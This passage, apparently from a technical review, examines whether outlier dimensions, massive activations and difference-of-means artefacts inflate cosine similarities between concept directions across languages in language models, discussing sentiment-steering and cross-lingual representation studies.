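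Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in the speech model wav2vec, and suggested that its vocabulary of a few dozen units was too small to have a very skewed frequency distribution. But *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports dimensions with disproportionately high average values in wav2vec2. Since Puccetti and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier only if disabling it damaged the model, both findings may be correct. If so, skewed word frequencies can't be the only source of large dimensions.

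Disabling the outlier dimensions makes BERT predict frequent words more often, but it makes most of the models that Macocco and colleagues studied predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. Both results involve frequency, but "outlier dimensions encode frequency" is too simple as a general statement, because it could refer to the frequency of the input token or of the token the model is about to predict.

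### How massive activations arise

Massive activations have a different and better understood origin. In the 2024 study that named them, Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that they act as constants, which the model needs but which don't have to vary with the input. Setting just four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their average values did no measurable harm.

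Sun, Chen and colleagues connect this to attention, the part of a transformer layer that brings in information from other tokens. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a token can't attend to nothing. In the models they studied, the tokens with massive activations receive most of the weight, and the information they pass on is nearly the same for every token that attends to them. Other researchers have suggested that this lets a model switch off attention where it isn't useful.

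Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zeroing experiment on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.3 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 6.9 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. They found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would badly damage. The size of a value is evidently a poor guide to its importance, even within one family of models.

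Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that these values arise when an early feed-forward block amplifies one particular direction. Each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately and multiplies two weighted sums of its input together. When the input is large along that direction, the product grows roughly with its square. They argue that the affected coordinates all respond to nearly the same direction, so they become massive together and in almost fixed proportions.

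Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this explanation. It assumes that one of the block's functions passes its input through almost unchanged, which they found to be approximately true in only one of six models. They attribute the massive activations to a single input coordinate, number 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. At the first token of one sample text, this coordinate had a value of 8.8 while every other coordinate stayed below 2, and the block's output then contained massive activations. To check that this coordinate was responsible, they fed the block random numbers. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in either of two other coordinates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the origin to one layer, and adds that the normalization step just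 before the feed-forward block contributes.

On both accounts, the model's weights determine which coordinates become massive and with what sign. Mao and colleagues used meaningless sequences of random tokens that could come from any language, and in the example they show, the massive activations appeared at a Czech word. A multilingual model should therefore put its massive activations in the same coordinates in English and French. This is one way to get matching signs, but it inflates the cosine of concept directions only if the massive values differ between examples with and without the concept.

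It is less clear why training produces such values. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these values make the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. In their experiments, massive activations and the model's accuracy under deliberate disturbances of the token vectors rose together during training. This is a correlation, and it is compatible with the attention account. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) examines when the values develop and how well a model's depth, width and number of attention heads predict their development.

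Models can be trained without massive activations, so they aren't an unavoidable result of learning language. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra trainable parameters that attention could use as a constant, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance. Owen and colleagues found that this method does not work in every model. They got their best results by periodically rescaling the weights and either adding the extra parameters or replacing the normalization layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also suppressed massive activations by changing the normalization, again without making the model worse at predicting text.

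These methods would allow a cleaner test than any correction made after training. Researchers could train two multilingual models on the same text, one with massive activations and one without, and compare the cosines between English and French directions in each. If both models translated equally well but only the first had cosines near 1, the high values would have little to do with shared concepts. The training studies measured activation sizes and performance but did not compare concept directions between languages.

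### Why a frequency gap could recur in every language

Massive activations are nearly constant, so they are a weak candidate for giving unrelated directions the same sign. An outlier dimension that follows word frequency is a stronger one. Suppose that coordinate *k* rises by an amount β for each unit of log frequency, in any language. The concept direction's value in that coordinate is then

$$v_k=\beta\,(\bar f^{+}-\bar f^{-})$$

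where the two terms in brackets are the average log frequencies of the words with and without the concept. The value depends only on the gap in frequency, whatever the words mean.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coordinate rises by 60 for every tenfold increase in word frequency, and that the positive words are about three times as common as the negative ones, which is about half of a tenfold increase on a log scale. The concept direction's coordinate is then about 30. If the French words have the same frequency gap and the remaining coordinates have a length of 10, the cosine is 0.90, as in the earlier example, even if the two directions share nothing else. If the French gap is half as large on the log scale, the French coordinate is 15 and the cosine is still 0.79. If the French gap were reversed, the cosine would be strongly negative.

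The argument depends on frequency gaps recurring across languages, and there is good evidence that they often do. Calude and Pagel (2011), in *How do we use language*, compiled the frequencies of words for 200 basic meanings in 17 languages from six families and described shared patterns of use. *Language statistics as a window into mental representations* reports very high correlations between the frequencies of 25 body-part words in 30 languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, with a few exceptions. If "hand" is more common than "elbow" in English, the same is probably true of their Hindi translations. Calude and Pagel, in *Frequency of use and basic vocabulary*, found that some kinds of words depart from the common pattern more than others, including function words, "left" and "right", and verbs such as "know" and "take". A frequency artefact should be less consistent across languages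 for concepts built from such words.

The evidence for sentiment is mixed. In *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) took established lists of emotional words in English, German and Spanish that were balanced overall, and found that people use the positive words more often in all three languages. The argument depends on a frequency gap like this recurring across languages. But in *Positivity of the English Language*, Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012) examined over 10,000 of the most common English words and found that the spread of positivity was broadly the same at every level of frequency. If so, a typical positive word is not much more common than a typical negative one. A researcher doesn't have to settle the general question, because only the gap in the particular word lists they use matters, and that is easy to compute.

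The final step, from recurring frequency gaps to inflated cosines between languages, is an inference. No published experiment appears to have varied the frequency gap between two word sets in a multilingual model and measured the effect on the cosine of the resulting directions. Puccetti and colleagues studied English models that differ considerably from today's, and Macocco and colleagues looked at the frequency of predicted words in the last layer.

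The inference could fail if the coordinate depends linearly on frequency rather than on its logarithm. Suppose the training data contains a hundred times more English than French. English words that occur 100 and 30 times per million tokens would have French translations that occur about 1 and 0.3 times. The gap between the two words is the same in both languages on a log scale, but a hundred times smaller in French on a linear scale. The French coordinate would then be 0.3 instead of 30, and the cosine between otherwise unrelated directions would drop from 0.90 to about 0.03. The correlations that Puccetti and colleagues report don't show which scale applies. Tokenization is another difficulty, because models often split words of less common languages into several pieces, and a piece's frequency may have little to do with the word's.

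The frequency argument applies most directly when a researcher compares lists of single words. If the researcher instead compares matched sentences at the final token, that token may well be the same full stop in both groups, in which case its frequency can't differ. Other differences between the groups could still recur across languages. Timkey and van Schijndel found that outlier dimensions respond to punctuation and position, and researchers often build the French examples by translating the English ones. If the annoyed messages contain more full stops than the pleased ones in English, their translations probably do too. This is again an inference, but it suggests that translating examples can copy an irrelevant difference into every language, even though it seems like careful matching.

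Word frequency is easier to rule out than most of these differences. A researcher can choose positive and negative words of equal average frequency in both languages and estimate the directions again. If frequency produced the large coordinate in the invented example, that coordinate would shrink to zero and the cosine would fall from 0.95 to 0.5, the cosine of the other coordinates. If the cosine stayed at 0.95, frequency would not be the explanation.

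## Whether subtracting two averages removes the shared part

People who read a high cosine as a shared concept have a good argument against the view that it is an artefact of anisotropy. Most of the evidence for anisotropy comes from activations, and subtracting two averages to produce a concept direction cancels whatever they have in common. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) makes a similar argument for a common variant of the method, saying that subtracting the average over the whole dataset reduces "the influence of general model biases".

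Subtracting the two averages removes only what has the same average in both sets of examples. Any difference between the averages remains, and a dimension with very large values may need to differ only slightly to dominate the result.

### What cancels

Suppose that the activation for example *i* in language *L* is a sum of five parts:

$$h_i = b + \ell_L + y_i\,w_L + B z_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *b* is an offset common to all activations, and $\ell_L$ is what the language adds. The number $y_i$ is 1 if the example has the concept and 0 if not, and $w_L$ is what the concept adds in that language. The list $z_i$ holds irrelevant properties of the example, such as its log frequency, length and position in the sentence, and the matrix *B* records how far each property moves each coordinate. The last term is everything else. Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

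$$v_L = w_L + B\,(\bar z_L^{+} - \bar z_L^{-}) + (\bar\varepsilon_L^{+} - \bar\varepsilon_L^{-})$$

Subtracting the two averages cancels the common offset and the language's own mean, however large they are. The last term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the researcher adds examples. The middle term depends on how the two sets differ, so adding examples doesn't shrink it. If this term is large and similar in English and French, the two directions will be similar even if the concept itself adds perpendicular vectors in the two languages.

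Two common precautions don't help with the middle term. One is to centre the activations first by subtracting their overall mean *m*. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compute all their similarities after centring, precisely because of anisotropy and outlier dimensions. That makes sense for activations, but it leaves a difference of means exactly as it was:

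$$(\mu^{+}-m)-(\mu^{-}-m)=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$$

The other precaution is to pair each example with a counterpart. Pairing the same examples differently gives the same direction, so pairing helps only if it leads the researcher to choose two sets that match in properties such as frequency and length.

### How constant a large dimension has to be

In five models, from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, Adler and colleagues found between 10 and 53 coordinates that exceeded 15 times the typical size in at least one layer. They regard these coordinates as nearly independent of the input. This supports the argument that subtracting two averages removes the shared part, because a value that is the same in both averages cancels.

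Even if subtracting two averages removes most of a large shared coordinate, what remains may still dominate the concept direction. For example, in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, one coordinate might average 100 while each of the others differs by 0.1 between the two sets. If the large coordinate is 1% higher in the positive set, it differs by 1 and supplies about 2% of the direction's squared length. If it is 10% higher, it differs by 10 and supplies 71%. So within the same model, a large dimension can have little effect on the direction for one pair of example sets and dominate it for another. A concept direction may also have only a small component along the axes of highest variance, in which case those axes have little effect on its cosine similarity with other directions.

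A word's position in the sentence, for example, can change such a coordinate. In Llama-3.2-3B, Adler and colleagues found that values in the massive-activation dimension were 1.2 to 1.8 times higher for words at the beginning or end of a phrase or sentence. If positive adjectives came last more often than negative ones, part of that difference would remain after subtracting the averages. However, the typical value in these dimensions was only about 0.7 at the tokens they examined, so the remaining part would be small in this case.

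The two sets of passages can also differ in length. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 ways of turning a passage's activations into one vector, using 17 concepts. For seven concepts, Agarwal rewrote the positive passages to make the negative ones and kept the two within 25 tokens of each other in length, so that no method could use length as a stand-in for the concept. For the other ten, the negatives came from different sources than the positives. A simple classifier scored above 0.90 (0.5 is chance) on six concepts, all with unmatched negatives, and near chance on five, all with rewritten negatives. Some of these concepts are surely harder than others, but part of the gap probably comes from differences in topic and style that remained in the unmatched sets. A difference of means would include those too.

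A researcher can also measure the problem by deliberately adding an irrelevant topic to the examples. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes such a test and reports the cosine between the resulting steering vector and the topic's direction. Adding the same topic to English and French examples would show how much cross-lingual similarity a known irrelevant difference can produce.

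### Two concepts measured against the same neutral set

Subtraction can also create similarity that wasn't there before. Suppose a researcher has average activations *a* for angry sentences, *p* for polite sentences and *n* for neutral ones, all measured from the overall mean. Suppose too that the three vectors are unrelated, meaning perpendicular to one another, and that each has length *r*. The researcher subtracts the neutral average from both of the others and compares the results:

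$$(a-n)\cdot(p-n)=a\cdot p-a\cdot n-n\cdot p+n\cdot n=r^2$$

$$|a-n|^2=|p-n|^2=2r^2,\qquad \cos(a-n,\,p-n)=\frac{r^2}{2r^2}=0.5$$

The two directions have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain −*n*. This happens even when no dimension is large, and collecting more sentences of the same kinds doesn't remove it. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.5 is 32 times the typical cosine of two random vectors, so anyone who used the 1/√*d* rule would call it a clear relationship.

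Subtracting the average of the whole dataset introduces a different bias. If the dataset consists of ten equally common and unrelated behaviours, the same algebra gives any two of them a cosine of −1/9, or about −0.11. The choice of comparison set alone can therefore change the cosine of two unrelated concepts from −0.11 to 0.5.

When a researcher compares English with French, each language normally has its own neutral set. If one set is a translation of the other, the two neutral averages probably share a component. If everything else is unrelated, the cosine between the directions is half the cosine between the neutral averages, so at most 0.5. That similarity may well reflect shared meaning, but only the meaning of the neutral sentences.

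*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows the same problem in real data. It estimates directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. Directions built from all ten speakers share the same voices. Estimating the directions from separate halves of the speakers showed that about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions had come from these shared voices. Even then, the direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other speakers and 0.60 with their direction for surprise, so the 0.65 on its own is not good evidence of a stable direction for anger. For sadness, the cosine between the directions from the two halves exceeded the cosine with any other emotion by 0.58.

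The control proposed earlier compares the English sentiment direction with French directions for other concepts. If all the directions are computed from the same neutral sentences or their translations, the control cosines will be too high, and a real similarity between the English and French sentiment directions may look unremarkable. Using separate neutral sentences for each concept avoids this.

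### Averaging over the tokens of a word

A massive activation can survive subtraction even if its value never changes. Suppose the first token of every text has the value *M* in some coordinate, and all other tokens have values near 0 there. A researcher who represents a word by the average over its *n* tokens records *M*/*n* in that coordinate, so the concept direction contains

$$v_k = M\left(\overline{1/n}^{\,+}-\overline{1/n}^{\,-}\right)$$

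where the bars denote averages over the positive and negative words. If *M* is 1,000 and the mean of 1/*n* is 0.50 for the positive words and 0.48 for the negative ones, the averages are 500 and 480, and the direction keeps a value of 20. If the rest of the direction has length 10, this one coordinate holds 400 of 500, or 80%, of the squared length. With the same gap in another language, the cosine would be 0.80 even if the rest had nothing in common.

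The assumption of a constant first-token value is realistic for some models. When Mao and colleagues ran random sequences through LLaMA-3.2-1B, values of around 400 appeared only at the first token, even without a start marker, the special token that many models expect at the beginning of a text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* examines Qwen3-4B, which has no start marker, with inputs from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens long. The first token's activation jumps in size at layer 7, then keeps nearly the same size and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input. The remainder after subtraction should therefore point along the same line in every language.

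Whether it points the same way along that line depends on which set has words with fewer tokens. Tokenizers tend to give common words a single token and split rare ones. If positive words are more common in both languages, they will probably also have fewer tokens in both, and the frequency gap from the previous section would then have an effect through token counts as well. This is an inference, but it can be checked in minutes with the word lists and the tokenizer.

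The effect is strongest for single words and almost vanishes for long passages. With *M* at 1,000, the averages for passages of 300 and 325 tokens differ by only 0.26. In models that do use a start marker, leaving it out of the average usually avoids the problem. However, Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-3-4B at ordinary words in the middle of a text, such as "polished" and "cold". If one list contains more of these words than the other, subtracting the averages again leaves some of the massive activation behind.

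### Sentiment directions from word lists in 11 languages

Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, report very high cosines between languages, and their method has most of the features just described. They studied Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, in versions without chat training. From a lexicon of English words that people had rated from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), they took words above 0.8 as the positive set and words below 0.2 as the negative set. The lists for the other languages were machine translations that kept the English ratings. They ran each word or phrase through the model by itself and averaged over its tokens to get its representation. For example, Qwen's tokenizer splits "abhorrence" into "ab", "hor" and "rence". The sentiment direction is the difference between the means of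 the two sets.

The cosine between the English and Javanese directions, averaged over all layers, was 0.983 in Gemma, 0.968 in Llama and 0.912 in Qwen. Laurent and colleagues say the high similarities between languages suggest a "universal" sentiment axis. They also built a multilingual direction from the word lists of all 11 languages. Its cosines with the individual languages' directions were higher still, partly because the combined list contains each language's own words.

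#### What the lengths suggest

The longest directions have lengths above 10,000 in Gemma, about 1,150 in Qwen and at most about 25 in Llama. Before steering, Laurent and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative words using single coordinates, and kept only the coordinates it used. This shortened the longest directions to about 500 in Gemma, under 50 in Qwen and under 2.5 in Llama.

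At the layer where the full Gemma direction is longest, the selected coordinates hold at most (500/10,000)², or 0.25%, of its squared length. For Llama the figure is about 1%. Sparse selection alone wouldn't normally shrink a direction this much. If the classifier had kept a tenth of Gemma's 2,560 coordinates and all were equally large, the length would have fallen to about 32% of the original, not 5%. The coordinates it left out were therefore larger on average than the ones it kept, unless it kept six or fewer.

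A coordinate affected by token averaging would behave this way. In the example above, its averages differ by 20, which is a lot compared with other coordinates. But individual words have values of 1,000, 500, 333 or 250, depending on whether they have one, two, three or four tokens. With that much spread, a difference of 20 hardly helps to tell a positive word from a negative one, so the coordinate would be of little use to a classifier. Braun found something related in English, where steering worked best for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were clearly separated along the direction.

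The change in length across layers supports the same conclusion. In Llama, the sentiment direction reaches its full length by layer 1 and stays about the same until the final layers. In Qwen, this happens by layer 6. Laurent and colleagues infer that these models treat sentiment as a "global, invariant attribute", but massive activations follow the same pattern. They appear in the second block of LLaMA-3.2-1B, which is layer 1 when counting from 0, and at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, which may be Laurent and colleagues' layer 6 under a different numbering. In Gemma, the sentiment direction lengthens gradually and peaks between layers 15 and 25, and Owen and colleagues found that massive activations in Gemma-3-4B also grow gradually across layers. After selection, the sudden steps disappear, and the length increases steadily towards the later layers in all three models.

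The Javanese directions are the shortest in every model, with lengths under 200 in Qwen. Laurent and colleagues suggest that low-resource languages occupy a more compact region of the model's space. Token counts could also explain the difference. The same test prompts took about 50 to 70% more tokens in Javanese than in English, depending on the model. Adding a token to a one-token word lowers 1/*n* by 0.5, but adding one to a three-token word lowers it by only 0.08. A language whose words are already split into several tokens would therefore tend to have a smaller gap in 1/*n* and a shorter direction.

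None of this proves that large dimensions produced the cosines. Laurent and colleagues didn't test this, and for Llama the answer would depend on whether the inputs had a start marker and whether the average included it. The coordinates that the classifier didn't select may also carry plenty of information about sentiment. The classifier consisted of 100 decision trees with at most seven splits each, so it could use at most 700 coordinates. It could also have ignored a coordinate that carried the same information as one it had already used, because the second would have added little.

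#### What happened when they steered

Adding the full directions to the models produced gibberish, including strings of non-words and endless line breaks, even at low strength and in only five layers. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to noise from steering every coordinate. Large coordinates could well be the cause. Adler and colleagues explain that each block rescales its input by a factor computed over all coordinates, so an error in one very large coordinate disturbs all the others. But any vector that is too long can break a model's output, and the gibberish alone isn't enough to identify the coordinates responsible.

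Steering with only the selected coordinates worked to varying degrees. The test used 1,000 neutral prompts per language, each steered once towards positive and once towards negative sentiment. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment of the output, and a separate program identified its language. An output counted as a success only if both its sentiment and its language were right. The table gives the results for the direction from English words. The last column is calculated from the reported rates.

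| Model | English–Javanese cosine | Success in English | Success in Javanese | Javanese prompts answered in Javanese | Right sentiment among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.983 | 95.0% | 37.8% | 66.0% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.968 | 66.4% | 4.7% | 29.9% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.912 | 44.5% | 10.2% | 49.1% | 21% |

Llama answered in Javanese less than a third of the time, and no sentiment direction could have succeeded in the other cases. Much of the failure therefore doesn't show that directions that look alike act differently. The last column adjusts for this, but a gap remains between Javanese and English, for which the corresponding figures are 95%, 67% and 53%. Some of that gap may be measurement error, since a native speaker agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 78% of 150 Javanese outputs, compared with 97% agreement for English. A model that writes poor Javanese may also be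 unable to express much sentiment in it, whatever direction one adds.

Laurent and colleagues also tested whether the choice of coordinates matters. In 100 trials on Gemma with prompts in Hausa, a low-resource language, steering with the selected coordinates gave the right sentiment 66% of the time, against 17% for the same number of randomly chosen coordinates in the same layers. On Qwen with Javanese prompts, the figures were 27% and 12%. This is good evidence that the selected part of the direction affects sentiment in both languages. However, the random sets weren't matched to the selected ones in vector length, so this isn't quite a random-direction control. The coordinates left out of the selection were probably larger, so a random set may have disturbed the model more.

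#### Two nearly parallel directions with slightly different effects

The multilingual direction gave mixed results. On Gemma it raised success in Basque from 54.7% to 60.7% but made almost no difference in Javanese (37.9% against 37.8%), and on Qwen it lowered success in Chinese from 53.4% to 48.0%. Since the multilingual and English directions are nearly parallel, Laurent and colleagues tested whether the gains came only from the difference in length. Using Gemma with Hausa prompts, they rescaled the English direction to the multilingual one's length and added it in the same layers and coordinates. The English direction gave the right sentiment in 61.4% of 2,000 outputs and the multilingual one in 64.4%. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the difference on a stricter measure that also requires the right language is not (56.5% against 58.9%). The multilingual list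 included Hausa words, which may explain the advantage.

A small difference in effect is not surprising, even at a cosine of 0.99. At that cosine, the part of one direction that is perpendicular to the other has √(1 − 0.99²), or 14%, of its length. For a Gemma direction of length 10,000, the perpendicular part is about 1,400 long, nearly three times the length of the whole vector the researchers used for steering.

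The cosines were also almost certainly computed from the full directions, because the classifier chose largely different coordinates for the English and multilingual versions. If the selected coordinates hold 0.25% of the squared length in both directions, they can change the cosine by at most 0.0025. Even if the parts used for steering pointed in opposite directions, the cosine would still be about 0.98. The cosine therefore depends almost entirely on coordinates that are not used for steering.

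### What would settle it

The study's results could mean that English and Javanese share a sentiment concept throughout the vector, or that the cosine comes almost entirely from large dimensions unrelated to sentiment. They could also reflect a mixture, in which the small selected part of the vector is shared to some degree and the large remainder produces the cosine. The mixture fits the evidence best, because the English direction changes the sentiment of Javanese text in Gemma, while the lengths suggest that large dimensions dominate the full vectors.

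The missing check is to calculate each coordinate's contribution to the English–Javanese cosine, and to do the same for an unrelated concept. One candidate is arousal, from calm to excited, which the lexicon also rates. A researcher could choose groups of high- and low-arousal words with the same average positivity, leave out any words in the sentiment lists, and compare the English sentiment direction with the Javanese arousal direction. Reporting the results layer by layer would show jumps that an average can hide. For example, if the cosine were 0.5 in the first six of Qwen's 36 layers and 0.995 in the other thirty, the average would be 0.912.

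If two or three coordinates accounted for nearly all of the similarity, and sentiment and arousal had a cosine near 0.95 or −0.95, the universal sentiment axis would be an artefact. If the similarity were spread over hundreds of coordinates, and sentiment and arousal had a cosine near 0, it would be specific to sentiment and hard to explain by large dimensions. If a few coordinates dominated for sentiment but not for arousal, the next step would be to match the positive and negative words for token count and frequency and see whether those coordinates shrink.

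## Whether anisotropy makes measures of cross-lingual sharing wrong

A doubt like the one about Laurent and colleagues' cosines applies to a larger literature, which measures how much a model's languages share overall rather than for a single concept. Anisotropy makes some of these measures useless, but others still detect the sharing.

### Outlier dimensions in two multilingual encoders

The early studies looked at encoders, transformers that read a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. Two common multilingual encoders are mBERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, and XLM-R, the multilingual counterpart of RoBERTa. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) calculated how much each coordinate in the last layer of both models contributes to the cosine between random words in English, Spanish, Arabic, Turkish, Sundanese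 and Swahili.

mBERT was anisotropic, with a mean cosine of 0.24 to 0.27 depending on the language, but no coordinate contributed more than about 4% of that mean. XLM-R was more anisotropic, with a mean of 0.95 or 0.96. One coordinate contributed 88 to 90% of it in every language, and a second contributed most of the rest.

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, did find outlier dimensions in mBERT. They used a different version of the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked mainly at layer 8. Two coordinates in that layer contributed 0.55 of a mean cosine of 0.73. They also checked the last layer on the same Wikipedia data as Rajaee and Pilehvar. Several coordinates still met their definition of an outlier, but the largest contributed only 0.03 of a mean cosine of 0.61. The two studies therefore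 disagree less than they seem to, since neither found a dominant coordinate in mBERT's last layer.

One condition for an inflated cosine between languages is that they have the same large coordinates, and the languages of XLM-R nearly do. Hämmerl and colleagues found that some outliers differ by language but that the largest occur in all or most languages. In layer 8 of XLM-R, coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of a mean cosine of 0.92. They also listed the ten largest coordinates for each of 36 languages, and the lists contained only 18 different coordinates. Choosing each language's ten at random from the model's 768 coordinates would have given about 290.

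Rajaee and Pilehvar also plotted mBERT's word activations by word frequency in English, Spanish and Arabic. In all three languages, words of similar frequency lay close together in a similar pattern. This supports the idea that frequency could affect several languages' concept directions in the same way, although the plots cover words from 500 sentences per language. It also suggests that frequency can have this effect without an outlier dimension, because mBERT has no dominant one in the layer they plotted. Deleting the largest coordinates therefore might not remove a frequency effect.

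Anisotropy may affect multilingual models more than monolingual ones. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) reports that multilingual models are more anisotropic, especially in later layers, even on a measure that subtracts the mean first. Rajaee and Pilehvar's results were mixed. They found that XLM-R was more anisotropic than RoBERTa, but mBERT was slightly less anisotropic than BERT by mean cosine.

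### What correction did to sentence matching

If the apparent sharing were only an effect of anisotropy, correcting for anisotropy should make languages look less alike. Hämmerl and colleagues tested several corrections on a task where the model matches sentences in 36 languages with their English translations by choosing the candidate with the highest cosine. For comparison, they included a multilingual Sentence-BERT, which was derived from XLM-R by further training on translated sentences.

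| Correction | XLM-R | mBERT | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 37.5% | 85.2% |
| Coordinate 588 set to zero | 53.0% | | |
| 18 largest coordinates set to zero | 60.1% | | |
| Top 12 directions of variance removed in each cluster of sentences | 69.0% | 45.8% | 86.4% |
| Whitening | 70.0% | 45.1% | 87.4% |

Coordinate 588 accounted for more than four fifths of XLM-R's mean cosine, but deleting it improved retrieval by less than three percentage points. The coordinate raises nearly every pair's cosine by a similar amount, so it seldom changes the top-ranked candidate. The more thorough corrections improved retrieval by almost 20 points, so other large directions must vary from sentence to sentence in ways that distort the ranking.

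Correction thus revealed more correspondence between languages, but not a perfect one. After whitening, the mean cosine between random sentences in XLM-R was almost zero, but accuracy was still 15 points lower than with unmodified Sentence-BERT. Hämmerl and colleagues attribute part of this gap to misalignment between languages. In plots of XLM-R's uncorrected activations, Arabic and English sentences occupy almost separate regions.

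Rajaee and Pilehvar got similar results by comparing mBERT's cosines with human ratings of sentence similarity. Removing the dominant directions raised the rank correlation from 0.31 to 0.46 for Spanish–English pairs and from 0.11 to 0.23 for Arabic–English pairs. Removing directions computed from English sentences alone still raised the correlations to 0.44 and 0.19, and they conclude that the dominant directions hold similar information in different languages. But one sentence in each of these pairs is English, so part of the gain may come from correcting the English embeddings. For pairs entirely in Arabic, removing the English directions raised the correlation only from 0.52 to 0.53, while removing Arabic's own raised it to 0.64, so the two languages' dominant directions probably overlap quite little.

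### Four measures of sharing on 21 models

Holmström and colleagues asked which measures of sharing remain reliable in anisotropic models. They compared 21 base models, meaning models without chat training, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The models come from five families: BLOOM and XGLM, which are older multilingual models, the mostly English OPT, and the newer Qwen3 and SmolLM3. The text was 1,012 sentences in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Turkish. They used four measures:

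- Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Zhou and colleagues used to compare separate models, here compares the arrangement of sentences in two languages.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) takes one coordinate at a time and correlates its values on sentences in one language with its values on their translations. It ignores the sign of each correlation and averages over all coordinates.
- Gaussian dominance keeps only the principal components (axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them) that together hold 98% of the variance. It fits a bell-shaped cloud to each language's tokens and reports how many tokens fit another language's cloud better than their own.
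- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) looks up the five nearest neighbours of each token, by cosine, using all coordinates. A language scores high if many of its tokens have neighbours from at least three other languages, and if most other languages appear somewhere among its neighbours.

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) introduced ILO in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*. They studied 31 languages and found that sharing was strongest in the middle layers, and stronger among widely used languages and within language families or regions.

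Holmström and colleagues used cross-lingual transfer as a yardstick. They trained each model further on English examples of five tasks (reading comprehension, logical inference, commonsense questions, topic classification and finding answers in a passage) and tested it in up to nine other languages. The transfer score is the average over the tasks. The table shows five of the models, with the mean cosine of random activations and the number of components needed for 98% of the variance.

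| Model | Mean random cosine | Components | Gaussian dominance | ILO | ANC | CKA | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

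### Why Gaussian dominance fails

In ten of the 21 models, two components held 98% of the variance at the layer where Gaussian dominance was highest. One may have been enough, since the method always keeps at least two. In these models the measure therefore covers only two dimensions and leaves out up to 5,118 others.

Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the language of an activation. At the layers with high Gaussian dominance, a classifier given only the plane did no better than chance (10% with ten languages), while one given everything except the plane was right 96 to 99% of the time.

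If the plane holds no information about language, the cloud for a token's own language will fit the token best only about one time in ten, and Gaussian dominance will be about 0.90. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 and SmolLM3 0.89, which is about what guessing would produce, so these scores don't show that sharing is almost complete.

Gaussian dominance can also understate sharing. XGLM-4.5B scores 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B, although it does far better on transfer and on ILO. Its variance is spread over 1,702 components, which still contain information about language, so tokens nearly always fit their own language's cloud. The score also depends on geometry within a single model. Instruction tuning reduced the number of components in BLOOM-560M from 20 to 2 and raised Gaussian dominance from 0.21 to 0.84, while ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37.

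Language identity may always have been in the remaining dimensions, to which Holmström and colleagues describe it as "relocated". Massive activations at the first token are a plausible source of the dominant components, because a few tokens with enormous values can account for nearly all the variance in a sample. If one token in 30 has the value 10,000 in some coordinate and all other tokens have values near 0 there, that coordinate's variance is about 3.2 million. A residual stream of 4,096 coordinates with a variance of 1 each has a total variance of only 4,096. The top component would then only separate first tokens from the rest, in any language, and language identity would have been in the other dimensions from the start. Repeating the analysis without first tokens would test this.

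A model can share concepts across languages even if a classifier can identify the language from its activations almost perfectly. The model has to keep track of which language it is writing, and in Dumas and colleagues' additive account, each activation is the sum of a shared concept part and a language part. In Qwen3-8B, the language is readable from the activations and the ILO is also high.

### Which measures predict transfer

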